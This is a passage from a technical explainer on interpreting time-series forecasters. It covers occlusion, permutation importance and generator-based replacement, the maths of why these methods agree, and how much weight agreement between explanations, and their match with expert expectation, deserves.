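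The method assumes that the model forecasts well, since a poor forecast adds noise to the gap. On monthly airline passenger numbers, the scores for a standard seasonal model highlighted lags 1, 12 and 13, while the network's scores also highlighted lag 9. Cardenas and colleagues describe the network as the weaker forecaster, but its test error in their appendix is lower than the seasonal model's (0.51 against 0.57), so poor forecasting doesn't obviously explain the extra lag.

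This method takes little extra computation, just one more forecast for each missing reading, but filling the oldest lags requires data from before the window. The replacement may still clash with the readings that follow it, because the forecast uses only earlier ones. In the hourly temperature example from the previous section, ignoring the next reading roughly doubles the unexplained variance. Each replacement is also a single best guess, so a long filled stretch will usually be smoother than real data. The method covers only series forecast solely from their own past values.

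### Learned generators

A generator is a second network that produces plausible values for the missing readings. With enough data, it can learn patterns that a regression misses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues' method, TimeX++, trains one network to choose which readings to keep and another to generate a complete series from the result. The training rewards series that resemble the data and leave the classifier's prediction unchanged.

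Of the replacement values compared, the generator's had the best density on all four artificial datasets and the best MMD on three. Removing the term that keeps the series realistic made the method worse at finding the readings that mattered. Its score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on one dataset but only from 0.759 to 0.748 on another.

A realistic series can still give a misleading explanation. The generator receives the full original series, including the readings marked for removal, and is trained to preserve the prediction, so it could pass on information that the mask was supposed to hide. Training also penalizes departures from a reference series in which random draws replace the removed readings, which limits this leakage but does not rule it out. TimeX++ also explains classifiers, so these results are only indirect evidence about forecasters. FIT and WinIT, the generator-based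 methods described in the previous section, missed a lag that the forecaster used directly.

### Training on masked windows

Developers can train a network on windows with missing readings, so that a gap is no longer unusual, instead of making the altered windows more realistic. TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++, does this with a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the original one. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes the surrogate as robust to masked inputs. The quality of the explanation is then limited by how well the surrogate imitates the original model, and the two may use different readings.

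Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, build the masking into the forecaster. Their model, IB-Forecast, normalises each window as RevIN does and subtracts a learned seasonal profile, such as the usual daily cycle. It then divides what remains into short blocks, each with its own gate. Closing a gate sets that block's departure from the profile to zero, so the model treats those readings as typical for the time of day and the window's overall level. Zheng and colleagues consider this more plausible than a raw value of zero.

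The assumption is that a regular cycle and the window's overall level describe an ordinary reading well. Accuracy fell only slightly with 13 to 20 per cent of the blocks open, as the mean squared error was at most 3.5 per cent higher than with the full input on the three datasets tested. IB-Forecast's average error over five datasets was 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best conventional network.

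Occlusion is easier to justify on a model trained on windows in which some blocks were replaced with the seasonal profile, because making the same replacement then produces a window like those in training. In a deletion test, occlusion was the best of the separate explanation methods on two of three datasets, but the model's own gates scored higher on all three. The test used the same replacement values as the gates, which probably favoured the gates.

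Closed blocks can still affect the forecast. Their readings contribute to the window's mean and standard deviation, which the model always uses, and the network that sets the gates takes every block as input. The explanation also applies only to the new network. An organisation that relies on another forecaster would have to replace it to benefit, and the gates would not show which inputs the old one had used.

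## Why occlusion and permutation tend to agree

Occlusion and permutation importance often rank inputs similarly. For example, *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025) presents a neural temperature forecaster and reports that the network's occlusion ranking closely matched a permutation ranking from a random forest. When an analyst applies both methods to the same forecaster, much of the agreement comes from how the scores are calculated. In this section, both methods measure the rise in test error, so they differ only in the values that replace the input.

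### Occlusion with random baselines

Suppose an analyst occludes temperature in every test window, using the temperature from one of those windows as the baseline, and records the rise in error, then repeats this with the temperature from each of the other windows. The average of these occlusion scores equals the permutation importance of temperature averaged over all possible shuffles, because those shuffles give each window every temperature in the test set equally often. This holds for any model and for any error that is an average over windows, such as mean squared or mean absolute error.

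Permutation importance is therefore occlusion with baselines drawn at random from the input's values. Sarpong and Commey describe the same relationship in reverse, treating a single baseline as the deterministic limit of random replacement. In the toy forecaster, occluding A with a baseline b raises the error by 0.36 × (1 + b²). If b is drawn from A's distribution, b² averages 1, so the average occlusion score is 0.72, which is A's permutation importance.

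### The squared-error identity

With squared error, the error after shuffling splits into two parts. Take one window with true outcome y. Let f(r) be the forecast when the value r replaces the chosen input, and let m be the mean of f(r) over all possible replacements. Then

(y − f(r))² = (y − m)² + (m − f(r))² + 2(y − m)(m − f(r))

Now average over the replacements. Neither y nor m depends on r, and m − f(r) averages zero, so the last term disappears. The middle term becomes the variance of f(r). Averaging over windows as well gives

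error after shuffling = error of the averaged forecast + variance of the forecast across replacements

The derivation doesn't depend on the model, its accuracy or the correlations between inputs. In the toy forecaster, averaging the forecast over replacements for A gives 0.3B + 0.2C, the same forecast as occlusion with the mean. Its error is 0.86 and the variance across replacements is 0.36. The two add up to the 1.22 found earlier by shuffling.

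Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found the same gap between two versions of permutation importance that analysts use interchangeably. The package scikit-learn shuffles the input and measures the error of the whole forest, while randomForestSRC can shuffle separately for each tree and average the trees' forecasts before computing the error. Bénard and colleagues prove that, with enough data and trees, the two scores differ by the variance of the forecast across replacements.

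The order of averaging matters for neural forecasters too. If an analyst averages the forecasts from 16 independent random replacements and then computes the error, only a sixteenth of the forecasts' variance remains in the score. Choi and colleagues instead average the errors from their 16 pairings of windows, which makes the score more precise but leaves the forecasts' full variance in it.

### Additive forecasters

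Suppose a forecaster is additive, meaning that its forecast is a constant plus a separate effect, g(x), from each input. In a linear model the effect is the weight times the input, but an effect can also be curved. Suppose also that the forecaster's errors average zero for every combination of input values.

The rise in mean squared error equals the mean squared shift plus twice the mean product of the original error and the shift, as shown earlier for occlusion. That mean product is zero here because the errors average zero whatever the inputs are. The other inputs keep their values, so their effects cancel and the shift is g(x) − g(r).

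Under shuffling, g(x) and g(r) are independent draws from the same distribution, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of either. This gives

permutation importance = 2 × variance of the effect

Under occlusion, the replacement is a fixed baseline b. The shift is the effect's departure from its own mean, plus the constant distance between that mean and g(b). The departure averages zero, so

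occlusion importance = variance of the effect + (mean effect − effect at the baseline)²

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove the permutation formula in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* and note that the formula depends strongly on the model being additive. For a linear model, the formula matches Hooker and Mentch's theorem.

In the toy forecaster, each effect equals its mean at a baseline of 0, so the distance is zero and the permutation scores are exactly double the occlusion scores.

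Neither formula includes the correlation among inputs, although it can change the effects a model learns in training. Gregorutti and colleagues work through a case with two inputs that are equally correlated with the target. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and every variable has variance 1. A third input, independent of the other two, has a correlation of 0.3 with the target.

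| Correlation within the pair | Weight of each | Occlusion of each | Permutation of each | Occlusion of third input | Permutation of third input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

When the pair becomes strongly correlated, both inputs in it score lower than the third input under both methods. Their scores fall because training has already divided the weight between them. Gregorutti and colleagues attribute the drop to one input still carrying similar information when the other is shuffled, but a trained model cannot compensate for a shuffled input.

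### When the rankings differ

For an additive forecaster that meets these conditions, each input's occlusion score is half its permutation score, plus the squared difference between its mean effect and its effect at the baseline. The two rankings are identical if this difference is zero for every input, and they can differ otherwise. The table shows three inputs.

| Input | Variance of the effect | Distance of the baseline from the mean effect | Occlusion | Permutation |
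|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Occlusion ranks P far above Q, while permutation ranks Q above P. The two methods would disagree on this order whenever P's baseline is more than 1 unit from the mean effect. Such a distance is easy to create by accident. In the earlier example, where the analyst inserted a zero for pressure before scaling, the baseline was about 20 units from the mean effect.

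Strong nonlinearity can create a distance between the mean effect and the effect at the baseline, even when the baseline is the input's mean. Suppose R is a temperature with mean 0 and variance 1, and its effect in a forecaster of electricity demand is R squared, because people use more power in both hot and cold weather. The mean effect is 1, but the effect at the mean temperature is 0, the lowest possible. Occlusion therefore scores R above Q, although the two tie under permutation. An analyst can detect this by comparing the error of the averaged forecast with the error after occlusion. Neither error includes the variance across replacements, so any difference comes from the choice of baseline.

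Neither formula holds when inputs interact. Suppose a network forecasts a flood, coded as 1, whenever at least one of two river sensors reads high. The sensors always give the same reading, which is high in 10 per cent of windows, and the forecasts are always right. Replacing one sensor's readings with 0 changes nothing, because the other still detects every flood, so its occlusion score is 0. Shuffling that sensor's readings causes a false alarm in 9 per cent of windows, so its permutation importance is 0.09.

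If the sensors were independent and a flood still occurred whenever at least one read high, the scores would be 0.09 for occlusion and 0.162 for permutation. Correlation affects both scores here because the network's response to one sensor depends on the other's reading.

Bénard and colleagues show where this dependence enters. They prove that the permutation importance of an accurate forest converges to the sum of three terms, which can also be calculated for the matching sensors:

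- **The accuracy that the best possible model would lose without the input.** This is 0 for either sensor, since the other is an exact copy.
- **The variance of the forecast across replacements.** This is 0.081.
- **The mean squared gap between two averages of the forecast**, one over shuffled values and the other over values that fit the remaining inputs. This is 0.009.

The last term is zero when the inputs are independent and grows as they become more dependent, and interactions can amplify it. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it. Averaging the forecasts before computing the error removes only the variance, so the last term remains.

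The rankings can also differ because the forecaster is wrong. Suppose an input with variance 1, independent of the others, has a true weight of 0.1, but the network has overfitted and gives it 0.3. Occlusion with the mean scores the input at −0.03, correctly showing that the forecaster would do better without it. Permutation scores it at 0.06, because the shuffled values still enter the forecast with the excessive weight and add noise. For a true weight t and a fitted weight w, permutation importance is 2tw and occlusion importance is 2tw − w², so occlusion importance is negative when the fitted weight is more than twice the true one.

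### What the two methods share

Apart from the replacement value, the procedures are almost the same. They have in common:

- **The network.** Neither method retrains it, so both score whatever one training run happened to produce.
- **The test data.** An unusually wet summer in the test period affects both sets of scores.
- **One-at-a-time removal.** Both leave the other inputs in place, so neither measures what the forecaster would lose if two similar inputs failed together.
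- **Broken dependence.** Both choose replacement values without regard to the other inputs, and so may create windows unlike any in the training data.

A fault in any of these can distort both scores in the same direction, which limits what their agreement can show. In the invented network that forecast too high when A and B were far apart, extrapolation raised B's score more than eightfold under both methods. The permutation scores for A and B were still about twice the occlusion scores, much as in the toy forecaster.

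The two methods' replacement values differ in ways that matter for time series. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from brain recordings, notes that permutation preserves a signal's overall statistical properties, unlike masking with zeros. A constant baseline such as zero removes the signal's variation as well as its timing.

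### The 80-method experiment

Covert and colleagues tested how much the replacement value matters. They combined several ways of removing inputs with five ways of summarising the effects, which gave 80 methods across three datasets. One removal method used a fixed default value, as in occlusion. Another drew random values from the data, as in permutation, but averaged the model's output over several hundred draws before scoring it. This averaging nearly eliminates the variance across replacements, so comparing the two methods mostly isolates the choice of baseline.

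The first dataset contained census records with 12 inputs, and a model made of decision trees predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The default was the mean for numerical inputs and the most common value for categorical ones. Across 256 individual predictions, replacing inputs with defaults gave very different scores from replacing them with random draws. Covert and colleagues attribute this to defaults poorly approximating values that fit the other inputs. Another possible cause, based on the arithmetic above, is that a decision-tree model's output at an average input can be far from its average output, and the score for a single prediction depends directly on that difference.

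A 14-layer network classified the handwritten digits in the second dataset, and the default was zero, the value of a blank pixel. Blank pixels therefore always scored zero, even though the gap at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9. Random draws can fill that gap with ink, which can reveal its importance.

Covert and colleagues also ranked the pixels of 100 digits by each method and deleted them from the top of the ranking. They measured the network's average loss (its error), where a higher value means a better ranking. With one-at-a-time removal, the default-value ranking scored 4.80 and the random-draw ranking 4.29 when deletion meant setting pixels to zero. When a second network, trained to cope with missing pixels, handled the deletions, the default-value ranking scored 0.40 and the random-draw ranking 0.88. Which ranking did better therefore depended on how pixels were removed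 in the test.

The experiment on the third dataset is the closest to ordinary permutation importance, because its scores measured error over the whole dataset. A logistic regression used the activity of 100 genes to classify breast cancers from 510 patients by subtype, and the default replacement value was each gene's mean. Most methods ranked ESR1 as the most important gene. Shapley values computed with different replacement values were also more alike than scores that used the same replacement values but summarised the effects differently.

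This agreement is unsurprising for logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each gene before converting the total into probabilities. A mean baseline sets each contribution to its own mean. These are nearly the conditions under which occlusion and permutation must produce the same ranking, but the formulas are only approximate because of the conversion to probabilities.

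## How much weight agreement between methods deserves

Scientists usually trust a result more when several methods produce it. A single thermometer that reads 30 degrees may be faulty, but if a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both read 30, the room is probably hot, because separate faults would rarely produce the same wrong number. Similarly, if occlusion and permutation importance both rank pressure first, the ranking is less likely to be an artefact of either method. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two methods often agree on wrong rankings, and their shared arithmetic suggests that they could.

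### The argument from robustness

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a test for psychological measures. They asked researchers to measure each trait, such as anxiety, with at least two very different methods and check that the results correlated. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method, since two questionnaires may agree only because people answer all questionnaires in a similar way.

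Philosophers call a result robust if different methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the practice of using several methods back to Aristotle and opens with Charles Peirce's comparison of good reasoning to a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Wimsatt also shows that if each of n methods has a probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ. Two independent methods that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would both be wrong 4 per cent of the time.

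In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (October 2026) defend agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Their software displays the results of three explanation methods side by side for one random forest. Two of them, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the forest's outputs near a given case. The software also shows how often each range of an input's values appears in the forest's decision rules. On German credit records, all three methods linked bad credit risk to long loans, large loans and savings below 100 marks, and the rules mostly supported this. On 2,148 weather events, the methods differed in the strength of the effects but showed the same general pattern.

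Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that such agreement makes a pattern less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but does not make the model correct, fair or causally valid. This modest claim is probably fair, but they judged agreement by eye and had no known truth to compare it with, so the study cannot show how often agreeing explanations are right. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP also estimate the same kind of quantity, so agreement between them mostly checks the calculation. For one input, the applicant's other instalment plans, all three methods indicated one direction and the rules indicated the opposite. Treating the three results as independent would overstate the evidence for them.

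### Independence and its critics

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition under which separate pieces of evidence add up. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Multiplying the prior odds of a claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the claim, their combined ratio is the product of their separate ratios. Independence here means that learning one piece doesn't change the probability of the other, whether the claim is true or false.

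A murder case they invented shows what can happen otherwise. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Sixty per cent of the La Jolla suspects are blond, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two clues' likelihood ratios would raise it to 69 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33 per cent.

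In practice, when methods agree on something false, the cause is more often a step they share. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure called the mesosome in bacteria with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think the sample preparation that both methods shared created it. But a conclusion that depends on a shared step can still be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could transform one type of bacterium into another. All six relied on the same purified sample, which critics suspected contained protein, but the conclusion was right.

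Stegenga and Menon see no problem with two methods sharing an assumption that is almost certainly true. For forecasters, whether sharing is a problem also depends on the claim. Both methods have to run the same network to test whether that network relies on pressure, so sharing it does no harm. But if the claim is that pressure carries information about rainfall, sharing the network is a problem, as with the sample preparation, because one odd training run could make both results wrong. Unrealistic altered windows are a shared problem for any claim about how the network behaves on real weather.

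Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, makes a similar distinction for scientific models. If several epidemic models all predict that an intervention will end an outbreak, the intervention's real effectiveness can't explain their agreement by itself, because the models might have been poor guides to reality. We also have to assume that the models are adequate for the question, and Harris argues that this requirement is a serious obstacle when their assumptions contradict one another. Agreement between occlusion and permutation importance is likewise only indirect evidence about the weather.

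Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that independence is the wrong standard, because good experiments often fail it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens and then powdered minerals, and they moved too. These experiments were nearly identical, but each ruled out a rival explanation. Motion in powdered stone, for example, cannot come from a life force in pollen. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when the favoured explanation predicts that the method will give the same result and a rival not yet ruled out predicts that it will not.

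This standard is easier to apply to importance scores than full independence is. An analyst can list the mistakes that might have produced a ranking and ask which of them would have made the second method disagree. Agreement also provides backup evidence, an idea that *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* develops. If the occlusion baseline turns out to be badly chosen, the permutation ranking still supports the same conclusion.

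### A worked likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an occlusion ranking is right, meaning that it correctly orders the inputs by how much the forecaster relies on them in realistic windows. The analyst then runs permutation importance. If the two methods agree 95 per cent of the time when the ranking is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, agreement gives

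probability right = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

| Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability right after agreement | Probability right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |

Both rows have the same 95 per cent rate of agreement on correct explanations, so a high rate is not enough to make agreement informative. In the top row, agreement moves the probability by 4 points and disagreement moves it by 30. When methods nearly always agree, their disagreements are therefore more informative than their agreements. Adding similar methods raises the probability slowly. With a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each, it would take 13 agreements, all independent given the claim, to raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

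Which row is closer to the truth depends on which mistake is more likely. If the main worry is a badly chosen baseline, the bottom row may be a fair guide, because permutation importance would often give a different ranking. If the main worry is extrapolation, the top row is closer, because extrapolation can distort both methods in the same way. In the invented network that forecast too high when A and B were far apart, both methods greatly inflated B's score and still agreed on the order A, B, C.

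### Measuring agreement against chance

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six measures of agreement, based on interviews with data scientists. Four compare the k inputs with the largest absolute scores in each ranking. The other two compare the order of any chosen set of inputs. The chance values in the table are for two random rankings of seven inputs, with k = 5 and positive and negative signs equally likely.

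| Measure | Definition | Value by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same position and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders | 0 |
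| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.50 |

A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore uninformative here, although a rank agreement of 0.7 would be striking. Feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, because two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three.

Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

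for n inputs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the toy forecaster, occlusion and permutation both give the order A, B, C, for a correlation of 1, while conditional importance gives A, C, B, for a correlation of 0.5 with either. Three inputs are too few for this to mean much, since two random orders would match exactly one time in six. With hundreds of inputs the difficulty is the opposite, because most scores are near zero and their order is largely noise, which can pull the correlation down even when the methods agree about every input that matters.

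Comparing signs is useful for occlusion shifts under two baselines. It adds little when the score is a rise in error, because nearly all such scores are positive for any input the forecaster uses sensibly.

Correlated inputs raise the level of agreement expected by chance. With 30 inputs, two random top-five lists share 5 × 5 / 30 = 0.8 inputs on average. If eight of the 30 are near-copies, such as neighbouring hours of temperature, and each method fills its top five at random from those eight, the lists share 5 × 5 / 8 = 3.1 inputs on average. The probability of sharing three or more is 2 per cent for random lists from all 30 inputs, but 82 per cent for random lists from the eight. An analyst who used the 2 per cent figure would find significant agreement about particular hours, although the methods agree only that temperature matters.

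One remedy is to compare scores for groups of inputs. Another is to shuffle the scores within each group many times and recompute the agreement after each shuffle, which shows how much of the agreement comes from the groups alone.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

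The researchers then compared six methods on models for tabular, text and image data. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they used four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input), the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. They did not test occlusion or permutation importance.

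On tables, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly. Higgs and colleagues found the same split between sensitivity scores and contribution scores on the Lorenz system. On news text, where k was 11, or about a quarter of a typical sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is low, though chance would give only about 0.02. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

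In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for a network that predicted a criminal risk score. When the explanations disagreed, participants often chose a method because of its theory or publication date (33 per cent), because its explanation fitted their intuition (32 per cent), or because people commonly use it for tabular data (23 per cent). The paper also reports that 86 per cent of a group of only 14 people either used arbitrary rules of thumb for disagreements in their own work or had no way to resolve them.

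Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, investigated why methods disagree, using simulated data in which they knew each input's true effect. They trained networks on 12 inputs, repeated this 200 times, and correlated each method's scores for an input with that input's true contributions across 1,000 test cases. With inputs scaled to a mean of zero, most methods' scores correlated strongly with the true contributions. Plain gradients did not, but they were very good at separating relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement comes from different baselines, and that ranking the scores within a single case exaggerates it.

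The toy forecaster shows how. Take a window in which A is 1.2, B is 1.5 and C is −1.

| Baseline for every input | Shift for A | Shift for B | Shift for C | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | −0.20 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.40 | C, B, A |

Changing the baseline reverses the order of the inputs. Across windows, however, the two scores for A always differ by 0.6, those for B by 0.3 and those for C by 0.2, so the two sets of scores for each input have a correlation of 1. A study that ranked inputs within each window could report severe disagreement even though both sets of scores describe the same linear rule.

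Koenen and Wright note that these simulations had no correlated inputs and no interactions. A forecaster's inputs are usually correlated, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement there.

### Shared settings

Sarpong and Commey turn this lesson into a principle in their July 2026 survey. They hold that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their settings, including the baseline and the distribution of replacement values. Otherwise it reflects the settings. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking a disagreement in this order:

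1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score inputs at the same level of detail.
2. Compare how they remove inputs and which baselines they use.
3. Measure the sampling error of each method by rerunning it with more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything so far matches.

Two methods that share all their settings should agree, so their agreement shows little more than the absence of a programming or sampling error. When the methods differ in a setting that could have changed the answer, agreement is evidence that the answer does not depend on that setting. For example, a ranking that holds under a zero baseline, a seasonal mean and random replacement is probably not an artefact of the baseline.

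The principle seems too strict even for disagreement. Different settings can reveal something about the model if the analyst knows what each setting should do. In the earlier electricity demand example, occlusion with the mean and permutation importance disagreed about temperature. That disagreement depended on the settings, but also on a curve in the forecaster's response, which a linear forecaster would not have produced.

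### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Agreement also depends on the model, and developers can raise it deliberately. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks both to be accurate and to have similar plain gradients and integrated gradients. They added a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between the two sets of scores, in both raw values and ranks, and tested the method on three tabular classification datasets.

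On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two targeted methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent on unseen cases. It also rose from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not target. Accuracy on an electricity dataset fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks still beat a linear model on all three datasets.

Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the specially trained networks might have achieved agreement by making every explanation uninformative, so they added inputs made of random numbers. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among the five most important inputs in 11.8 per cent of cases for ordinary networks and 9.1 per cent for the specially trained ones. Chance alone would produce this in over 98 per cent of cases. The explanations therefore still distinguished useful inputs from useless ones, though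 this is an easy test.

The training left the explanation methods unchanged but made the networks behave more like linear models, for which many of these methods give closely related answers. Linearity was not the whole cause, because penalising large weights, a standard technique, made networks about as linear without improving agreement. The experiment shows that the same two methods could agree to very different degrees on two networks of similar accuracy. High agreement may reflect a network's smoothness more than the quality of its explanations. It also gives no evidence of how an earlier network, trained without the extra term, made its forecasts.

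### Which agreements tell more

Schupbach's standard suggests choosing the second method by the mistake it could expose. The table applies this to a high occlusion score.

| Possible mistake | Would permutation importance expose it? | A more telling comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is far from ordinary values | Often | Occlusion with several baselines |
| The network responds oddly to unrealistic windows | Rarely | Conditional importance |
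| Other inputs carry the same information | No | Retraining without the input |
| The test period was unusual | No | The same scores for another period |
| The training run was unusual | No | The same scores for a network with another seed |

In the toy forecaster, A ranks first under occlusion, permutation, conditional and retraining importance. B ranks above C only under occlusion and permutation. The four methods treat shared information very differently, so A's first place is much better supported than B's lead over C. Agreement between occlusion and permutation alone would have supported both findings equally.

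Comparing the sizes of the scores can reveal more than comparing their ranks. For a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance divided by conditional importance equals the input's variance divided by the variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For B this ratio is 1 / 0.19, or about 5.3. In the invented network that responds oddly to mismatched temperatures, permutation importance is 1.54, but conditional importance stays at 0.034 because conditional permutation rarely creates such mismatches. The ratio is therefore about 45. A ratio this far above 5.3 suggests that permutation importance is measuring the network's response to inputs outside the range of ordinary windows, although a strongly curved response could also change the ratio.

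### What disagreement between the two methods can diagnose

Before looking for a cause, the analyst should score the same inputs on the same test windows with both methods, using the rise in mean squared error as the score. The permutation scores need enough shuffles to be stable. The analyst should then divide each input's occlusion score by its permutation score. By the formulas in the previous section, this ratio is at least 0.5 for an additive forecaster whose errors average zero for every combination of inputs. A ratio clearly below 0.5 means that the forecaster is not additive or that its errors are related to its inputs.

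| Occlusion divided by permutation | Earlier example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | Toy forecaster, every input | Additive response and a neutral baseline |
| Far above 0.5 | Pressure set to zero before scaling | Baseline far from ordinary values, or a curved response |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Two identical river sensors (ratio 0) | Inputs that interact, or too large a weight |
| Below 0 | Overfitted weight of 0.3 where 0.1 is correct (ratio −0.5) | Too large a weight |

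The analyst can check which cause is responsible. If the ratio is far above 0.5, the analyst can try other baselines. A bad baseline usually affects only its own score, while a curved response makes the scores change in a regular way as the baseline moves across the input's range. If the ratio is below 0.5, the analyst can multiply each original forecast error by the shift that occlusion causes and average the results. For the overfitted weight, this average is −0.06 because the forecaster overreacts to the input. For the river sensors, it is zero because the original forecasts were always right. Occluding both sensors together then raises the error from 0 to 0.1, which shows that each sensor had been compensating when only the other was occluded.

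A ratio of 0.5 does not rule out inflated scores, since A and B also have ratios close to 0.5 in the invented network whose scores are inflated.

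## Agreement with domain knowledge and with a second model

Analysts also compare a ranking of inputs with what experts know about the subject, and with the ranking from a different model trained on the same data. Both comparisons use information from outside the forecaster, so they can expose faults that occlusion and permutation importance share. But a ranking can match what experts expect without describing how the forecaster works, and two good forecasters can rely on different inputs.

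### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. Researchers often confuse the two, but an explanation can have one without the other. For example, a second network trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing text about any prediction, but that text need not reflect what the model that made the prediction computed.

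The lifeguard network from the first section, which does not use temperature, is an example of the reverse. A faithful explanation of it ranks ice-cream sales first, which looks absurd. Most experts would accept an explanation that ranked temperature first, but it would be wrong about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of the explanation. People who need an explanation don't understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that measure how well people perform a task with the explanation's help. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have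 nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

They also argue that every explanation simplifies, so none is perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input. A set of importance scores might describe a forecaster well on ordinary days and badly in a heatwave, and an expert who approved the overall ranking would not notice the difference.

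### What a match with expectation is worth

Suppose occlusion shows that a temperature forecaster relies mainly on recent temperatures. A meteorologist would expect this, but almost any reasonably accurate forecaster would give the same result, even one with a serious fault. So would the simple rule "tomorrow will be like today". The likelihood ratio described in the previous section is therefore close to 1.

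*TempShap* (2026) introduces a Shapley-based method for scoring each variable at each lag and compares several types of network on three real datasets. On two of the datasets, the same variable ranked first for every type. But the importance of most variables was spread almost evenly across the input window, and the type of network that relied most on recent values changed from one dataset to the next. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a match on the leading variable is weaker evidence than a match on the weight of recent lags, because more forecasters would produce it.

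Analysts can also stop looking for faults too early when a ranking matches their expectations, because they have little reason to check the baseline, the scaling and the code unless the ranking looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily, and in the study by Krishna and colleagues, about a third of the choices between conflicting explanations were based on intuition.

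Suppose that 60 out of 100 rankings are correct and look right. The other 40 are faulty, but only 20 of those look odd. If analysts investigate and correct every odd ranking, 20 faulty ones remain. All 100 rankings now look right, so plausibility cannot help anyone find the remaining faults.

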